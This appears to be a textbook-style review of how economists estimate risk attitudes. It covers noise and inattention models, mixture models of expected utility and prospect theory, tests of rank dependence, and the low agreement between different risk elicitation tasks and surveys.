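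In their model, a student weighs the benefit of choosing well against the effort it takes. If the effort is worthwhile, she chooses according to her r, which varies somewhat from one choice to the next. Otherwise she answers at random. The probability of a risky choice is therefore

e × P(risky if attentive) + (1 − e) × ½,

where e is the probability that she makes enough effort. Unlike a fixed tremble, e can change with the stakes, the difficulty of the task and the number of questions she has already answered. Students made more careless mistakes when the task was harder, when less money depended on the answer and when they were tired. For the median student, moving from the harder design to the easier one made sufficient effort 30% more likely.

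Leaving effort out of the model biased the estimate of risk aversion by about 50% for the median student on the harder design, but made little difference on the easier one. As in the examples of partial inattention, the direction of the bias depended on both the task and the student's risk attitude, so researchers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Repeating the same task doesn't remove the bias either, because the student is likely to be inattentive again.

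The model estimates effort indirectly, from the pattern of inconsistent choices, and a student who compares the lotteries carefully but has no firm preference may produce a similar pattern. Two further results support interpreting the estimates as effort. The estimates predicted how noisy the same students' choices were in a separate task with more than two lotteries, as well as their scores on a low-stakes numeracy test.

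An earlier version of Belzil and Jagelka (2024) also compared noise in utility with noise in r. Both models gave the same distribution of risk aversion once they included effort. In this experiment, allowing for inattention therefore mattered more than following Apesteguia and Ballester's advice about where to put the remaining noise.

### Noise in tests of the common ratio effect

Errors can also make people who obey EUT appear to violate it. In a common ratio test, the subject chooses between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4, and then between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Both chances of winning in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, which under EUT can't change which option is better. The common ratio effect, one form of the Allais paradox, is the tendency to take the sure $3 in the first choice but the chance of $4 in the second.

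Suppose every subject obeys EUT with r = 0.5 and has Fechner errors with μ = 0.25. They all prefer the $3 option in both choices. The second choice divides the probabilities by four, which also divides the difference in expected utility by four and makes errors more likely. As a result, 85% take the $3 option in the first choice but only 60% in the second. If the errors are independent, 34% of subjects will show the common ratio effect and only 9% the reverse. An experimenter who expected the two patterns to be equally common would wrongly reject EUT.

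Whether the false effect appears depends on the form of the errors. Contextual utility produces it too, because the best and worst prizes are the same in both choices. Luce errors do not, because both expected utilities fall by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. Random parameters do not produce it either, because dividing the probabilities by four leaves the subject's preference unchanged whatever r she draws. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, consider random parameters a more natural fit with EUT, because every choice then follows from some expected utility function. If they are right, the traditional comparison is fair.

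McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) instead tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. Subjects stated the sure amount that was as good as a gamble like the 80% chance of $4. They also stated the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4. Under EUT the two amounts should be equal, and for someone with r = 0.5 both are $2.56. Noise may scatter the second answer more widely, but it won't move the mean if the errors average out. The researchers found no systematic common ratio effect, although individuals varied a good deal. People whose valuations showed the effect were also more likely to show it in their choices.

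Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that errors that average out in utility do not average out in dollars. Because the utility curve flattens, an error that raises utility adds more dollars to the stated amount than an equal error that lowers utility subtracts. If the subjects with r = 0.5 and μ = 0.25 state amounts in this way, their answers average $2.58 in the first question and $2.81 in the second, which again looks like a common ratio effect. The median is $2.56 in both, so counting the people who state a higher amount in the second question is safer than comparing averages. But that count can also be misleading if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

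They recommend returning to choices and rejecting expected utility theory only if the majority choice changes between the two problems. In the example, 85% and 60% are both above one half, so this test correctly finds no violation. An earlier review found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78% of 143 studies. Under the stricter test, 41% of those studies show the effect and 7% show the reverse.

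The majority test works for one person who repeats a choice, or for a group of similar people, but it can fail in a mixed group. Suppose 60% of subjects take the sure $3 nine times in ten, while the other 40% strongly prefer the chance of $4 and almost never take the $3. With Fechner errors, dividing the probabilities by four lowers the first group's rate of choosing the $3 option to 63% and raises the second group's to 23%. The share of all subjects choosing that option falls from 54% to 47%, so the majority changes even though everyone obeys EUT. This can explain small shifts around one half, but not large ones such as a fall from 80% to 30%, because these errors only move each person's choice rate towards one half.

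In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, under the stricter test, the common ratio effect appears in 10% of cases and the reverse in another 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference mainly to the lotteries. Earlier researchers had concentrated on a narrow range of prizes and probabilities, and outside that range even simulated subjects who follow prospect theory often don't show the effect. The 41% therefore applies to the lotteries researchers have traditionally used and can't be read as the general rate at which people violate EUT.

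## Letting more than one theory explain the data

Experimenters usually finish with a verdict for or against expected utility theory (EUT). Harrison and Rutström (2008), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, argue that economists should stop looking for a single winner. Their argument has four steps:

1. Economists usually test theories of choice as a race. They fit each theory to all the choices and keep the one that fits best.
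2. They then apply the winner to everyone, even if it won narrowly.
3. But some people may choose as EUT describes and others as prospect theory describes, and one person may do both in different tasks.
4. A statistical model should therefore estimate how much of the data each theory accounts for.

If the third step is right, a race between theories gives some people the wrong theory and distorts the winner's parameters, because they have to fit people whom the theory doesn't describe. Two experiments can also pick different winners just because they have different mixes of people or tasks. The fourth step, however, also needs a set of choices that can distinguish between the theories.

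### From a race to a share

A mixture model gives EUT a share π of the choices and prospect theory the other 1 − π. For each choice, the researcher calculates how probable the subject's answer is under each theory and averages the two probabilities, using the shares as weights. The log-likelihood is the sum

ln L = Σ ln[π × L(EUT) + (1 − π) × L(prospect theory)].

The computer then searches for π and the parameters of both theories at the same time. Suppose, with those parameters fixed, that the theories give these probabilities to two observed answers:

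| | EUT | Prospect theory | Mixture with π = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second answer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Both answers | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

EUT wins the race by 0.32 to 0.27. The mixture does better than either theory, and its likelihood is highest when π is 0.6.

This calculation allows each choice to follow a different theory. If one person gave both answers and the researcher assumes that each person always follows the same theory, she must multiply the probabilities of the two answers under each theory before averaging across theories. The likelihood is then π × 0.32 + (1 − π) × 0.27, which is highest when π is 1. The same two answers therefore give EUT a share of 60% if π is a share of choices, or 100% if it is a share of people. Harrison and Rutström counted choices because they wanted to allow for a subject who changes her approach between tasks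 or weighs two criteria at once.

### Half the choices in Florida

Harrison and Rutström applied the model to 9,311 choices by the 158 Florida students whose risk aversion Andersen and colleagues had estimated under EUT. Each student saw the prizes presented in one of three ways. One group of 63 chose among lotteries that paid between $0 and $15. Another 58 received $15 at the start and chose among lotteries that could take some or all of it away. The remaining 37 received $8 and could gain or lose up to $8. Final payments were the same in all three groups to within a dollar.

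The framing helps separate the theories. In Harrison and Rutström's version of EUT, people add the initial sum to the prize, so gaining $5 is the same to them as starting with $15 and losing $10. Under prospect theory, they take the initial sum as their reference point and treat anything less as a loss. Harrison and Rutström used the original 1979 version of prospect theory, in which the weight on a prize depends on its probability but not on its rank.

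They estimated that EUT accounted for 55% of the choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 69%. The estimates for prospect theory changed a good deal once it no longer had to fit every choice:

| | Prospect theory for all choices | Prospect theory in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for gains, α | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Exponent for losses, β | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Loss aversion, λ | 1.38 | 5.78 |
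| Probability weighting, γ | 0.91 | 0.68 |

When prospect theory alone was fitted to everybody, the probability weighting parameter was not significantly different from 1, and losses counted only a little more than gains. In the mixture model, probability weighting and loss aversion were both strong.

For prizes above $1, loss aversion rises by less than the jump in λ suggests. When gains and losses have different exponents, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain depends on its size, as λ × x^(β−α). With the mixture estimates, this ratio is 5.8 for $1, 3.6 for $5 and 2.6 for $15. If Harrison and Rutström had measured the prizes in cents, the same preferences would have given a λ of about 23. With the estimates for all choices, the ratio is about 1.4 at all three amounts, so loss aversion is still stronger in the mixture, but less than twice as strong at $15.

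It is also unclear how much better the mixture fits. Harrison and Rutström used the Vuong test, which compares how well two models fit the data choice by choice. It overwhelmingly favored prospect theory over EUT. It also favored the mixture over prospect theory alone, but the test statistic was −0.56, well within the range of chance. The test is a poor guide to this second comparison because prospect theory alone is the mixture with π set to zero. The confidence interval for the share, which stays well away from 0 and 1, is better evidence that each theory explains some of the choices.

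In a further model, the share and all the other parameters could vary with the students' characteristics. Prospect theory fitted women's choices more often than men's (p = 0.002). Harrison and Rutström also emphasize differences between ethnic groups, but the effects of ethnicity on the share were not significant. Many students were almost certainly EUT types, but most of the others were only probably prospect theory types, so the students did not divide clearly into two groups.

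### Loss aversion depends on the reference point

The estimates of λ so far assume that students took the initial sum as their reference point. Andersen and colleagues made the same assumption when they fitted cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to these data, and found a λ below 1, which means that losses counted for less than gains. They then raised the reference point from $0 to $10 in steps of ten cents, and the estimate of λ rose steadily. The model fitted best with a reference point of $4.50, where λ was 2.72 (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 3.54). In their 2008 review, Harrison and Rutström report a similar result, a λ of 2.51 with a reference point of $4.60.

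One set of students has therefore produced all of these estimates:

| Version of prospect theory | Reference point | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, all choices | Initial sum | below 1 |
| Original, all choices | Initial sum | 1.38 |
| Cumulative, all choices | $4.50 | 2.72 |
| Original, 45% of choices | Initial sum | 5.78 |

Suppose a student takes a sure $5 over an even chance of $15 or nothing. Her choice could reflect the curvature of her utility function or loss aversion, depending on the reference point we assume. If her reference point is $0, neither option involves a loss, so without probability weighting her choice must come from curvature, and it implies an r above 0.37. If she was counting on $4.50, winning nothing is a loss of $4.50, and she will refuse the gamble even with linear utility if λ is above 2.11.

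It is therefore risky to calculate λ as if the other parameters were known, as researchers did in the Vietnamese villages. Researchers need to estimate all the parameters in one likelihood, so that a change in one estimate can alter the others. Joint estimation reveals the trade-offs between parameters, but the data may not be enough to identify each one separately.

Some independent evidence supports a reference point of $4.50. Students were paid for three choices, so $4.50 per choice comes to $13.50, and other students from the same population had expected to earn about $31 from a whole session with several tasks. But Andersen and colleagues see a danger of circularity, because a researcher who is sure that people are loss averse can keep trying reference points until loss aversion appears. They chose the reference point that fit the data best, which is a better rule than choosing the one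 that gives the most familiar λ, but it still assumes that all 158 people shared a single reference point.

### Sorting people into types

Later researchers have mostly estimated what share of people each theory describes. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) used certainty equivalents for real gains and losses from two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one. In all three, about 80% of subjects distorted probabilities in the way prospect theory describes. The rest weighted probabilities almost linearly and came close to maximizing expected value. The model assigned nearly everyone to one of the two types with a probability close to 1.

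Conte, Hey and Moffatt (2009), in *Mixture models of choice under risk*, found the same split with a different task. They used data from John Hey's experiment, in which 53 students at the University of York answered the same 100 lottery pairs on five separate days. They let risk attitudes vary from person to person within each type, so that they would not mistake a difference in curvature for a difference in theory. They estimated that 80% of the population followed rank-dependent utility (RDU) and 20% EUT, with a 95% confidence interval for the RDU share from 69% to 91%. Compared with RDU alone, the mixture raised the log-likelihood by 144 points with only four extra parameters.

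Long questionnaires partly explain why so few people were hard to classify, so the two results are weaker evidence for distinct types than they seem. If a student's typical answer is 2% more probable under RDU than under EUT, the odds in favor of RDU after 500 answers are about 20,000 to 1, even when the student barely distorts probabilities.

Many of the York students in the RDU group may be like this. Conte and colleagues' estimates imply that about three in ten of the group have a γ between 0.9 and 1.1. With γ = 0.9, a 10% chance gets a weight of 12% and a 50% chance a weight of just under 50%, which is the same as EUT for most purposes. Conte and colleagues accept that the share of people who really depart from EUT is somewhat below 80%.

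The sorting may also reflect how consistent people are. In the York estimates, the EUT group's choices were more than twice as noisy as the RDU group's. Since the model gives each group a single level of noise, it may place an erratic student in the EUT group because that group allows for larger errors, regardless of how she weights probabilities. Comparing this model with a mixture of two RDU groups with different noise levels could show how much of the 144-point gain depends on EUT.

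### Why the shares move

The York share also depends on the formulas chosen for utility and probability weighting. Conte and colleagues tried two utility functions, one with constant relative risk aversion and one with constant absolute risk aversion. They combined each with Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and with a power function, w(p) = p^γ, under which a person is either pessimistic at all probabilities or optimistic at all of them.

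| Utility | Weighting function | RDU share | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant relative | Tversky–Kahneman | 80% | −6,716 |
| Constant relative | Power | 59% | −6,773 |
| Constant absolute | Tversky–Kahneman | 75% | −7,286 |
| Constant absolute | Power | 70% | −7,419 |

The headline figure of 80% comes from the best-fitting version, but that version did not fit significantly better than the others in Conte and colleagues' tests. The confidence interval of 69% to 91% is therefore too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty about which formulas are right.

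The choice of task also matters. In *Detecting Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes with Mixed Gambles*, Santos-Pinto, Bruhin and colleagues (2022) had people accept or reject gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. About half behaved as EUT predicts, and the study found no evidence of loss aversion, although such gambles seem well suited to revealing it. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) instead used lotteries that tend to produce the Allais paradox. They allowed for a third type, whose valuation of a lottery depends on what the alternative offers, and estimated that 38% of people followed CPT, 34% belonged to this third type and 28% followed EUT. A model limited to EUT and CPT would have had to assign the third type to one of those two theories.

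| Experiment | Share of | EUT |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, lottery pairs with gains and losses | choices | 55% |
| Switzerland and China, certainty equivalents | people | about 20% |
| York, lottery pairs with gains | people | 20% |
| Accepting or rejecting mixed gambles | people | about 50% |
| Lotteries that provoke the Allais paradox | people | 28% |

Harrison and Rutström expected this variation. In earlier experiments, people's choices had fit EUT better when every prize was possible in both lotteries than when some prizes were impossible in at least one. They regard the changing share as a finding about where each theory works. This reply is reasonable as long as nobody treats 55% or 20% as a fact about the population. But to predict choices in a new task, an economist would need to know how the share varies with the task, and it isn't possible to learn that from five experiments that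 differ in so many ways.

The assumed form of the errors can also change the estimated share. *Stochastic Expected Utility and Prospect Theory in a Horse Race* compares prospect theory with a version of EUT whose noise can itself generate the Allais paradox and the fourfold pattern. In the fourfold pattern, people seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses. If the EUT part of a mixture has simpler errors, such choices will be counted as prospect theory. The Swiss and Chinese estimates carry a related risk because they rely on certainty equivalents, where, as Wilcox showed, a randomly varying r can look like probability weighting.

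### Two processes or one unknown one

The economist Richard Quandt raised a more basic objection to mixtures in 1974. Even if the estimated share is between 0 and 1, a single unknown process may have produced all the choices, and a blend of two wrong models may just approximate it better than either does alone.

Harrison and Rutström reply that Quandt assumed a single process, and that the share has a direct interpretation once we allow for two. But their reply shows only that two processes are possible. Suppose everyone follows RDU, with γ spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. Estimating a mixture of EUT and a single RDU type would probably still give a sizeable EUT share, made up of people with γ close to 1.

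When theories make similar predictions, the share, π, may also be hard to estimate from the data. The likelihood is then nearly flat, or has several peaks, and the computer may stop at one that isn't the highest. Harrison and Rutström recommend fixing π at a series of values and plotting the highest likelihood at each, which at least reveals the problem. They also warn that adding more theories makes the likelihood flatter.

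Harrison and Rutström's basic mixture model has six parameters and is estimated from more than 9,000 choices, so there is little risk that it fits noise. The risk is greater in the version with personal characteristics. There, the effect of being female on λ has a 95% confidence interval from −24 to 16, so the data contain almost no information about it. Harrison and Rutström reject the usual statistical penalties for extra parameters because they see no reason to prefer smaller models as such. Without a penalty, the natural safeguard is to test a model on choices not used to estimate it, but neither they nor Conte and colleagues report doing this.

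Even an imperfect mixture model can correct a mistake that would go unnoticed under a single theory. Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010), in *Rationality on the rise*, studied why relative risk aversion increases with the stakes, which Holt and Laury had attributed to the utility function. When Fehr-Duda and colleagues allowed for different types and for probability weighting, they found that the increase came mainly from a majority group that weighted probabilities differently at high stakes, and that utility curvature could not account for it. This is a problem for both EUT, which has no probability weighting, and prospect theory, which assumes that the weights don't depend on the size of the prizes.

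### Whether prospect theory is the right partner

A mixture model can only divide the data among the theories the researcher includes. If prospect theory is wrong about the people who violate EUT, its 45% or 80% share shows only that something other than EUT is needed. The most direct challenge to prospect theory concerns rank dependence, the assumption in both RDU and CPT that a prize's rank affects its weight.

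Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, found a way to measure rank dependence without assuming any formula. For example, a lottery might offer a 40% chance of some prize X, a 30% chance of $20 and a 30% chance of $10. The experimenter adds $1 to the $20 prize and measures how far the $10 prize can fall before the subject is no better off than with the original lottery. Under EUT, this amount does not depend on X, and if utility is also linear, it is always $1.

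Under RDU, the answer depends on whether X is above or below $20. For a subject with linear utility and γ = 0.61:

| | Weight on $20 | Weight on $10 | Acceptable fall in the $10 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = $15, so $20 is the best prize | 0.32 | 0.47 | 68 cents |
| X = $30, so $20 is the middle prize | 0.16 | 0.47 | 35 cents |

Raising X from $15 to $30 should therefore cut the acceptable fall by about half. Bernheim and Sprenger found that it changed by between −3% and +3%, and they could rule out changes of more than 7% with 95% confidence. The same subjects showed the familiar pattern of probability weighting when they valued lotteries with two prizes, and the CPT parameters estimated from those valuations implied changes of roughly 20% to 40%.

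One objection is that subjects may have ignored X because it appears in both versions of the lottery. Bernheim and Sprenger therefore ran another version of the experiment in which they raised X and lowered both other prizes, which left no common prize to ignore. They again found no rank dependence. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Chen Li, Peter Wakker and George Wu replied in 2020 that subjects' choices had reflected rules of thumb instead of preferences, and that earlier tests designed to avoid such rules had confirmed rank dependence. The added version of the experiment answers the objection that subjects ignored X, but it can't exclude every other shortcut. The evidence against rank dependence is therefore strong for this kind of question and less certain for other kinds.

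Going back to the 1979 version of prospect theory doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the experimenter splits a 40% chance of $30 into a 20% chance of $31 and a 20% chance of $29. If weights ignore rank and γ is 0.61, the two smaller chances have a combined weight of 0.52, compared with 0.37 for the single one, so the split should make the lottery much more attractive. Bernheim and Sprenger found that subjects valued lotteries less after such a split, and they suggest that people dislike complicated lotteries. This result bears on Harrison and Rutström's mixture, which used the 1979 version, while the evidence against rank dependence bears on the RDU group in York. EUT still fails to explain some choices in both studies, but those choices may need a different theory.

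Harrison and Todd Swarthout tested the other distinctive part of CPT, the separate treatment of losses. They estimated the full set of CPT parameters from choices by undergraduates and MBA students with substantial real money at stake. Most individuals behaved as if a loss from money they had received at the start was just a smaller payment, which CPT does not allow for. RDU was the best single description of both the individuals and the pooled choices.

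Defenders of CPT can reply that people don't feel a loss when the experimenter has just handed them the money. Harrison and Swarthout's results partly support this reply, because CPT did better when subjects had earned the initial sum, although RDU still outperformed it. But if people don't feel the loss of money they were just given, then the estimates of λ from Florida, where the initial sums were also a gift, don't measure loss aversion either.

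### Predicting choices without choosing a theory

A researcher who only wants accurate predictions might drop the named theories. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson, David Bourgin and colleagues collected online choices for about 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. Some networks had to follow the structure of EUT or prospect theory but could learn any shape for the utility and weighting functions. With enough data, less restricted networks predicted better.

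Even in the restricted networks, where the computer found the best functions it could, the older theories performed worse than models in which the value of one gamble could depend on the other. This is evidence against a common defense of those theories, that they fail only when researchers choose poor formulas.

Peterson and colleagues then looked for a simpler model that kept most of the accuracy, and settled on one with two utility functions and two weighting functions. The pair of gambles determines how much each function contributes. This is good evidence for part of Harrison and Rutström's third step, that no single rule covers all tasks. It is weaker evidence about differences between people, because the networks predicted group averages. A 60% share for one gamble can come from a population in which everyone wavers between the two, or from one in which three-fifths always choose that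 gamble.

The accuracy may also be partly specific to the data. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Tobias Thomas, Dominik Straub and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on the online choices did not predict choices in a laboratory dataset well. Online participants split closer to 50–50 between the gambles, even when one was clearly better, which suggests that they chose more randomly. A flexible model fits the noise in its sample along with the preferences. Structural models can have the same problem, but they at least have a separate noise parameter that the researcher can adjust.

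Some purposes require more than prediction. Gao and colleagues, for example, could judge insurance decisions only because they had estimated what each risk was worth to the person facing it. A network that predicts whether someone will buy a policy doesn't give that value, but an estimated r or γ does, as long as it describes her preferences and not just her mistakes.

### What a latent parameter is

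These disputes leave open what the parameters refer to. An estimated λ of 2.72 could describe a state in the student's head, perhaps a mechanism that amplifies losses. Or it could summarize a pattern in her choices, as a batting average summarizes a player's season without identifying anything inside him.

Harrison and the philosopher and economist Don Ross defend the second view, drawing on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a chess program to protect its queen, and she can predict well without knowing anything about its code. Dennett considers the pattern she relies on real because it lets her predict the program's moves far more simply than a list of its internal states would. Harrison and Ross argue that preferences are patterns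 of this kind in a person's behavior in her circumstances, and that an economist can estimate them without finding a corresponding part of the brain.

This view considerably weakens Quandt's objection. If a share of 55% is a summary, Harrison and Rutström only have to show that two theories describe the choices more economically or more accurately than one, not that students have two separate mechanisms and switch between them. Their own wording is less clear on this point, since they write of latent decision-making processes and mention theories in which two selves compete within one person.

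Andersen and colleagues also allow both readings. They see a structural model as a way to describe a decision process in as much detail as one likes, and they apply this view to a theory by the psychologist Lola Lopes. In her theory, a person judges a lottery partly by how it balances security against potential and partly by its chance of reaching some target. A mixture model can estimate how much each criterion contributes, whether or not people consciously use both.

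Psychologists studying how people decide can collect other evidence, such as what people say while deciding or which information they look up. In one study that Andersen and colleagues discuss, people moved a mouse to uncover prizes and probabilities, and seemed to be trading prizes off against probabilities. This counts against a theory in which people never make such trade-offs. But some people might still follow that theory's simpler rule after a first look at the expected values, or only on some choices. Andersen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed to infer a decision process from such data heroic and speculative.

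If λ measures a fixed mechanism, at most one of the four estimates from the Florida students can be right. If it instead summarizes behavior, each can be a fair description given its reference point and the other theories in the model, but economists can't yet rely on any of them to describe behavior elsewhere. Even a summary that fits well is not enough for some questions. For example, a government might want to know whether explaining the odds would change how people choose insurance. It can't learn from estimates based on past choices whether people weight probabilities as they do because they care about them that way or because they find them hard to understand.

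## Giving the same people several tasks

An estimate of r is most useful if it still describes the person when the task changes. Researchers test this by giving the same people several tasks and comparing the answers.

In their 2008 review, Harrison and Rutström reported on 53 students who each completed a choice list, a series of random lottery pairs and a menu of gambles. They estimated r at 0.75, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively. At these values, the coin toss for $36 or $4 is worth about $13.90, $15.90 and $14.70, so the three methods give similar results for the group.

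Two methods can give the same average for a group and still disagree about every person in it. Suppose half of a group has an r of 0.2 on the list and 1.1 on the menu, and the other half has the reverse. Both methods then give an average of 0.65, but they rank the two halves in opposite order of risk aversion. An experimenter who wants to know whether risk aversion explains a person's bids in an auction needs individual values, or at least a reliable ranking.

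### The same people, different values of r

Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks in random order. These were the bomb task, Holt and Laury's list, a menu of six gambles, and a list of choices between one lottery and a series of sure amounts. Each student was paid for one task drawn at random, and a risk-neutral student could expect to earn about €12 whichever task was drawn.

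Zhou and Hey (2017), in *Context matters*, asked 96 people many more questions: 48 choice lists, 80 separate lottery pairs, 54 questions based on the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure and 81 allocation questions. In an allocation question, the subject divides 100 tokens between two possible events and is paid for the tokens placed on the event that occurs. With so many answers, they could estimate r separately for each person and method. They left out 20 people for whom at least one estimate failed.

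The table shows the estimates under expected utility theory (EUT). Zhou and Hey's estimates are medians of the individual values, and the others are for the whole group.

| Method | Harrison and Rutström | Holzmeister and Stefan | Zhou and Hey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice lists between lotteries, or of mixed types | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Separate lottery pairs | 0.51 | | 0.54 |
| Menu of gambles | 0.66 | 0.39 | |
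| One lottery against sure amounts | | 0.84 | |
| Bomb task | | 0.63 | |
| BDM procedure | | | 0.33 |
| Allocation | | | 1.05 |

No method consistently gives the highest estimate of risk aversion. Choice lists gave a higher r than separate pairs in Harrison and Rutström's experiment but a much lower one in Zhou and Hey's, so a researcher can't convert one measure into another by adding a fixed amount.

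The rankings of individuals agreed only weakly across tasks. In Innsbruck, rank correlations between tasks ran from 0.22 to 0.37. In Zhou and Hey's data, correlations between estimates of r ran from 0.04 to 0.51. The lowest was between choice lists and separate pairs, although people choose between two options in both.

Zhou and Hey also estimated r under rank-dependent utility (RDU). Within any one method, the estimates under the two theories had correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. Changing the method therefore reordered people far more than changing the theory. Estimates of the probability weighting parameter γ were even less consistent across methods, with correlations of at most 0.22.

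Some of the disagreement may come from the error specifications, which differed between methods. For choice lists, Zhou and Hey assumed that a person makes the same error in all ten rows, and for separate pairs, that she makes a new one each time. In the other two methods, the errors were in money instead of utility. When Zhou and Hey tried a different error specification for the allocation questions, the new estimates of r under EUT correlated with the old ones at 0.985. They did not repeat this check for the other methods.

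### Nine lists with one layout

These methods differ in layout, length and the kind of answer they require. Csermely and Rabas (2017), in *How to reveal people's preferences*, removed most of those differences. They gave 96 people in Vienna nine choice lists with the same layout, and set the prizes so that switching at a given row implied the same range for r on every list. The lists differed in whether one option was a sure amount and in what changed from row to row: the odds, the higher prize, the lower prize, the sure amount or a combination. Someone with a constant r who obeys EUT should switch at the same row on all nine.

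Few people can have done so. Most looked strongly risk loving when they chose between a sure amount and a lottery with changing odds, but risk averse when they chose between two lotteries and the higher prize changed. On average, including a sure amount lowered the measured r by about 0.5, changing the odds lowered it by 0.3, and changing the lower prize raised it by 0.2.

The first of these effects complicates Crosetto and Filippin's suggestion that a sure sum makes people cautious by turning lower prizes into losses. In Vienna, people took more risk when a sure sum was available. This may be because subjects don't feel they already have a sum that changes with every row, or because loss aversion matters less than other features of the lists.

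The lists also ranked people differently. Holt and Laury's version had no significant rank correlation with any of the others. However, Csermely and Rabas used a strict threshold (p < 0.001) because they made so many comparisons. With 96 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to meet that threshold, so their result rules out close agreement but not a weak relationship.

### Whether people notice the difference

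Immediately after each decision, Holzmeister and Stefan asked the Innsbruck students to rate how risky it was on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings followed the estimates closely. Students on average rated their decisions as riskier where the group's r was lower.

Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that the variation was deliberate and that economists should not call it inconsistent. If students had stable preferences and had not noticed that they were taking more risk in one task than in another, they would have rated all four decisions as equally risky.

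Students could rate the riskiness of their choices in two tasks differently even if their preferences were the same in both. With the Innsbruck prizes, a student with r = 0.5 would collect 33 boxes in the bomb task, which leaves her with nothing a third of the time. From the menu, she would choose an even chance of €18 or €4.50. She could reasonably call the first choice riskier, although both follow from the same r. This can't explain why the ratings also followed the estimated r, so the students probably knew when they were taking more risk. But they could have taken it for many reasons, including a rule of thumb that the task happened to suggest.

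Poor understanding did not seem to cause the inconsistency. Students who scored better on a numeracy test, or on questions about the tasks, were no more consistent than the others.

### Asking people how willing they are to take risks

Psychologists often use survey questions instead of lotteries. The best-known question, from the German Socio-Economic Panel, asks people to rate from 0 to 10 whether they are generally willing to take risks or try to avoid them. In 2011, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues compared the answers with paid lottery choices and considered the question a valid low-cost substitute. Crosetto and Filippin point out, however, that it explained only about 6% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.25.

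Frey, Pedroni and colleagues compared many more measures, 39 in all, in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017). In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing them. Twenty-two were self-ratings of attitudes and tendencies, including the German question. Nine came from behavioural tasks, such as choice lists, other lottery choices and the balloon task, and eight recorded risky activities such as smoking, drug use and gambling.

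*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later combined data from 33 long-running panels, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The table gives the average correlations from both studies.

| Correlation | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Between two self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 |
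| Between two reports of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Between two behavioural measures | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Between a self-rating and an activity | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Between a self-rating and a behavioural measure | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Between an activity and a behavioural measure | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a common rule of thumb that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more. None of these averages reaches 0.5. Frey and colleagues ranked all 1,507 people on each behavioural measure, and the rankings agreed only slightly better than random ones would have.

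Even so, Frey and colleagues found a common factor, which they call R by analogy with g, the general factor of intelligence. They used a bifactor model, which divides each score into a part shared with all the measures, a part shared only with similar measures, and a remainder. R emerged from the self-ratings and extended to the reported activities. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which used the same data, R accounted for 61% of the variance that all the factors together explained, but most of the variance in a single measure can still be specific to that measure. Choices among lotteries had a separate factor.

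A common factor can be reliable even if the measures behind it agree poorly, because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one. By the standard formula, the average of n measures that correlate at c has a reliability of

nc / (1 + (n − 1)c).

The average of 22 self-ratings with an average correlation of 0.20 has a reliability of 0.85, while the average of nine behavioural measures with an average correlation of 0.08 has a reliability of only 0.44. Averaging a few lottery tasks will therefore give a better measure than any single task, but still a poor one.

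Mata, Frey and colleagues see R as evidence that risk preference has the same structure as other major psychological traits. A sceptic can reply that the self-ratings correlate partly for reasons that have little to do with risk. Several are parts of the same questionnaire, some measure impulsiveness, and all depend on how people like to see themselves. R is more than a style of answering because it is also linked to the activities people report, but those reports come from the respondents too.

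### How much noise lowers a correlation

The simplest explanation for low correlations is measurement error. If the errors in two tasks are independent of each other and of people's true attitudes, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second),

where a task's reliability is the correlation it would have with an exact repetition of itself.

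Some common tasks are very unreliable by this standard. Csermely and Rabas had each person repeat three of the nine lists about half an hour later, without mentioning the repetition. The rank correlation between first and second answers was 0.23 for Holt and Laury's version and 0.45 for the list in which only the higher prize of a lottery changed, a design based on work by Drichoutis and Lusk. Even if these two lists measured exactly the same attitude, we should expect a correlation between them of only √(0.23 × 0.45), or about 0.32. These figures are rough because only about 32 people repeated each list.

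Crosetto and Filippin had people play the bomb task five times, and the choices in different rounds correlated at about 0.35 on average. Only about 30% of players kept all five choices within ten boxes of each other. The correlations between different tasks in Innsbruck, 0.22 to 0.37, are hardly lower than the average correlation between rounds of the bomb task.

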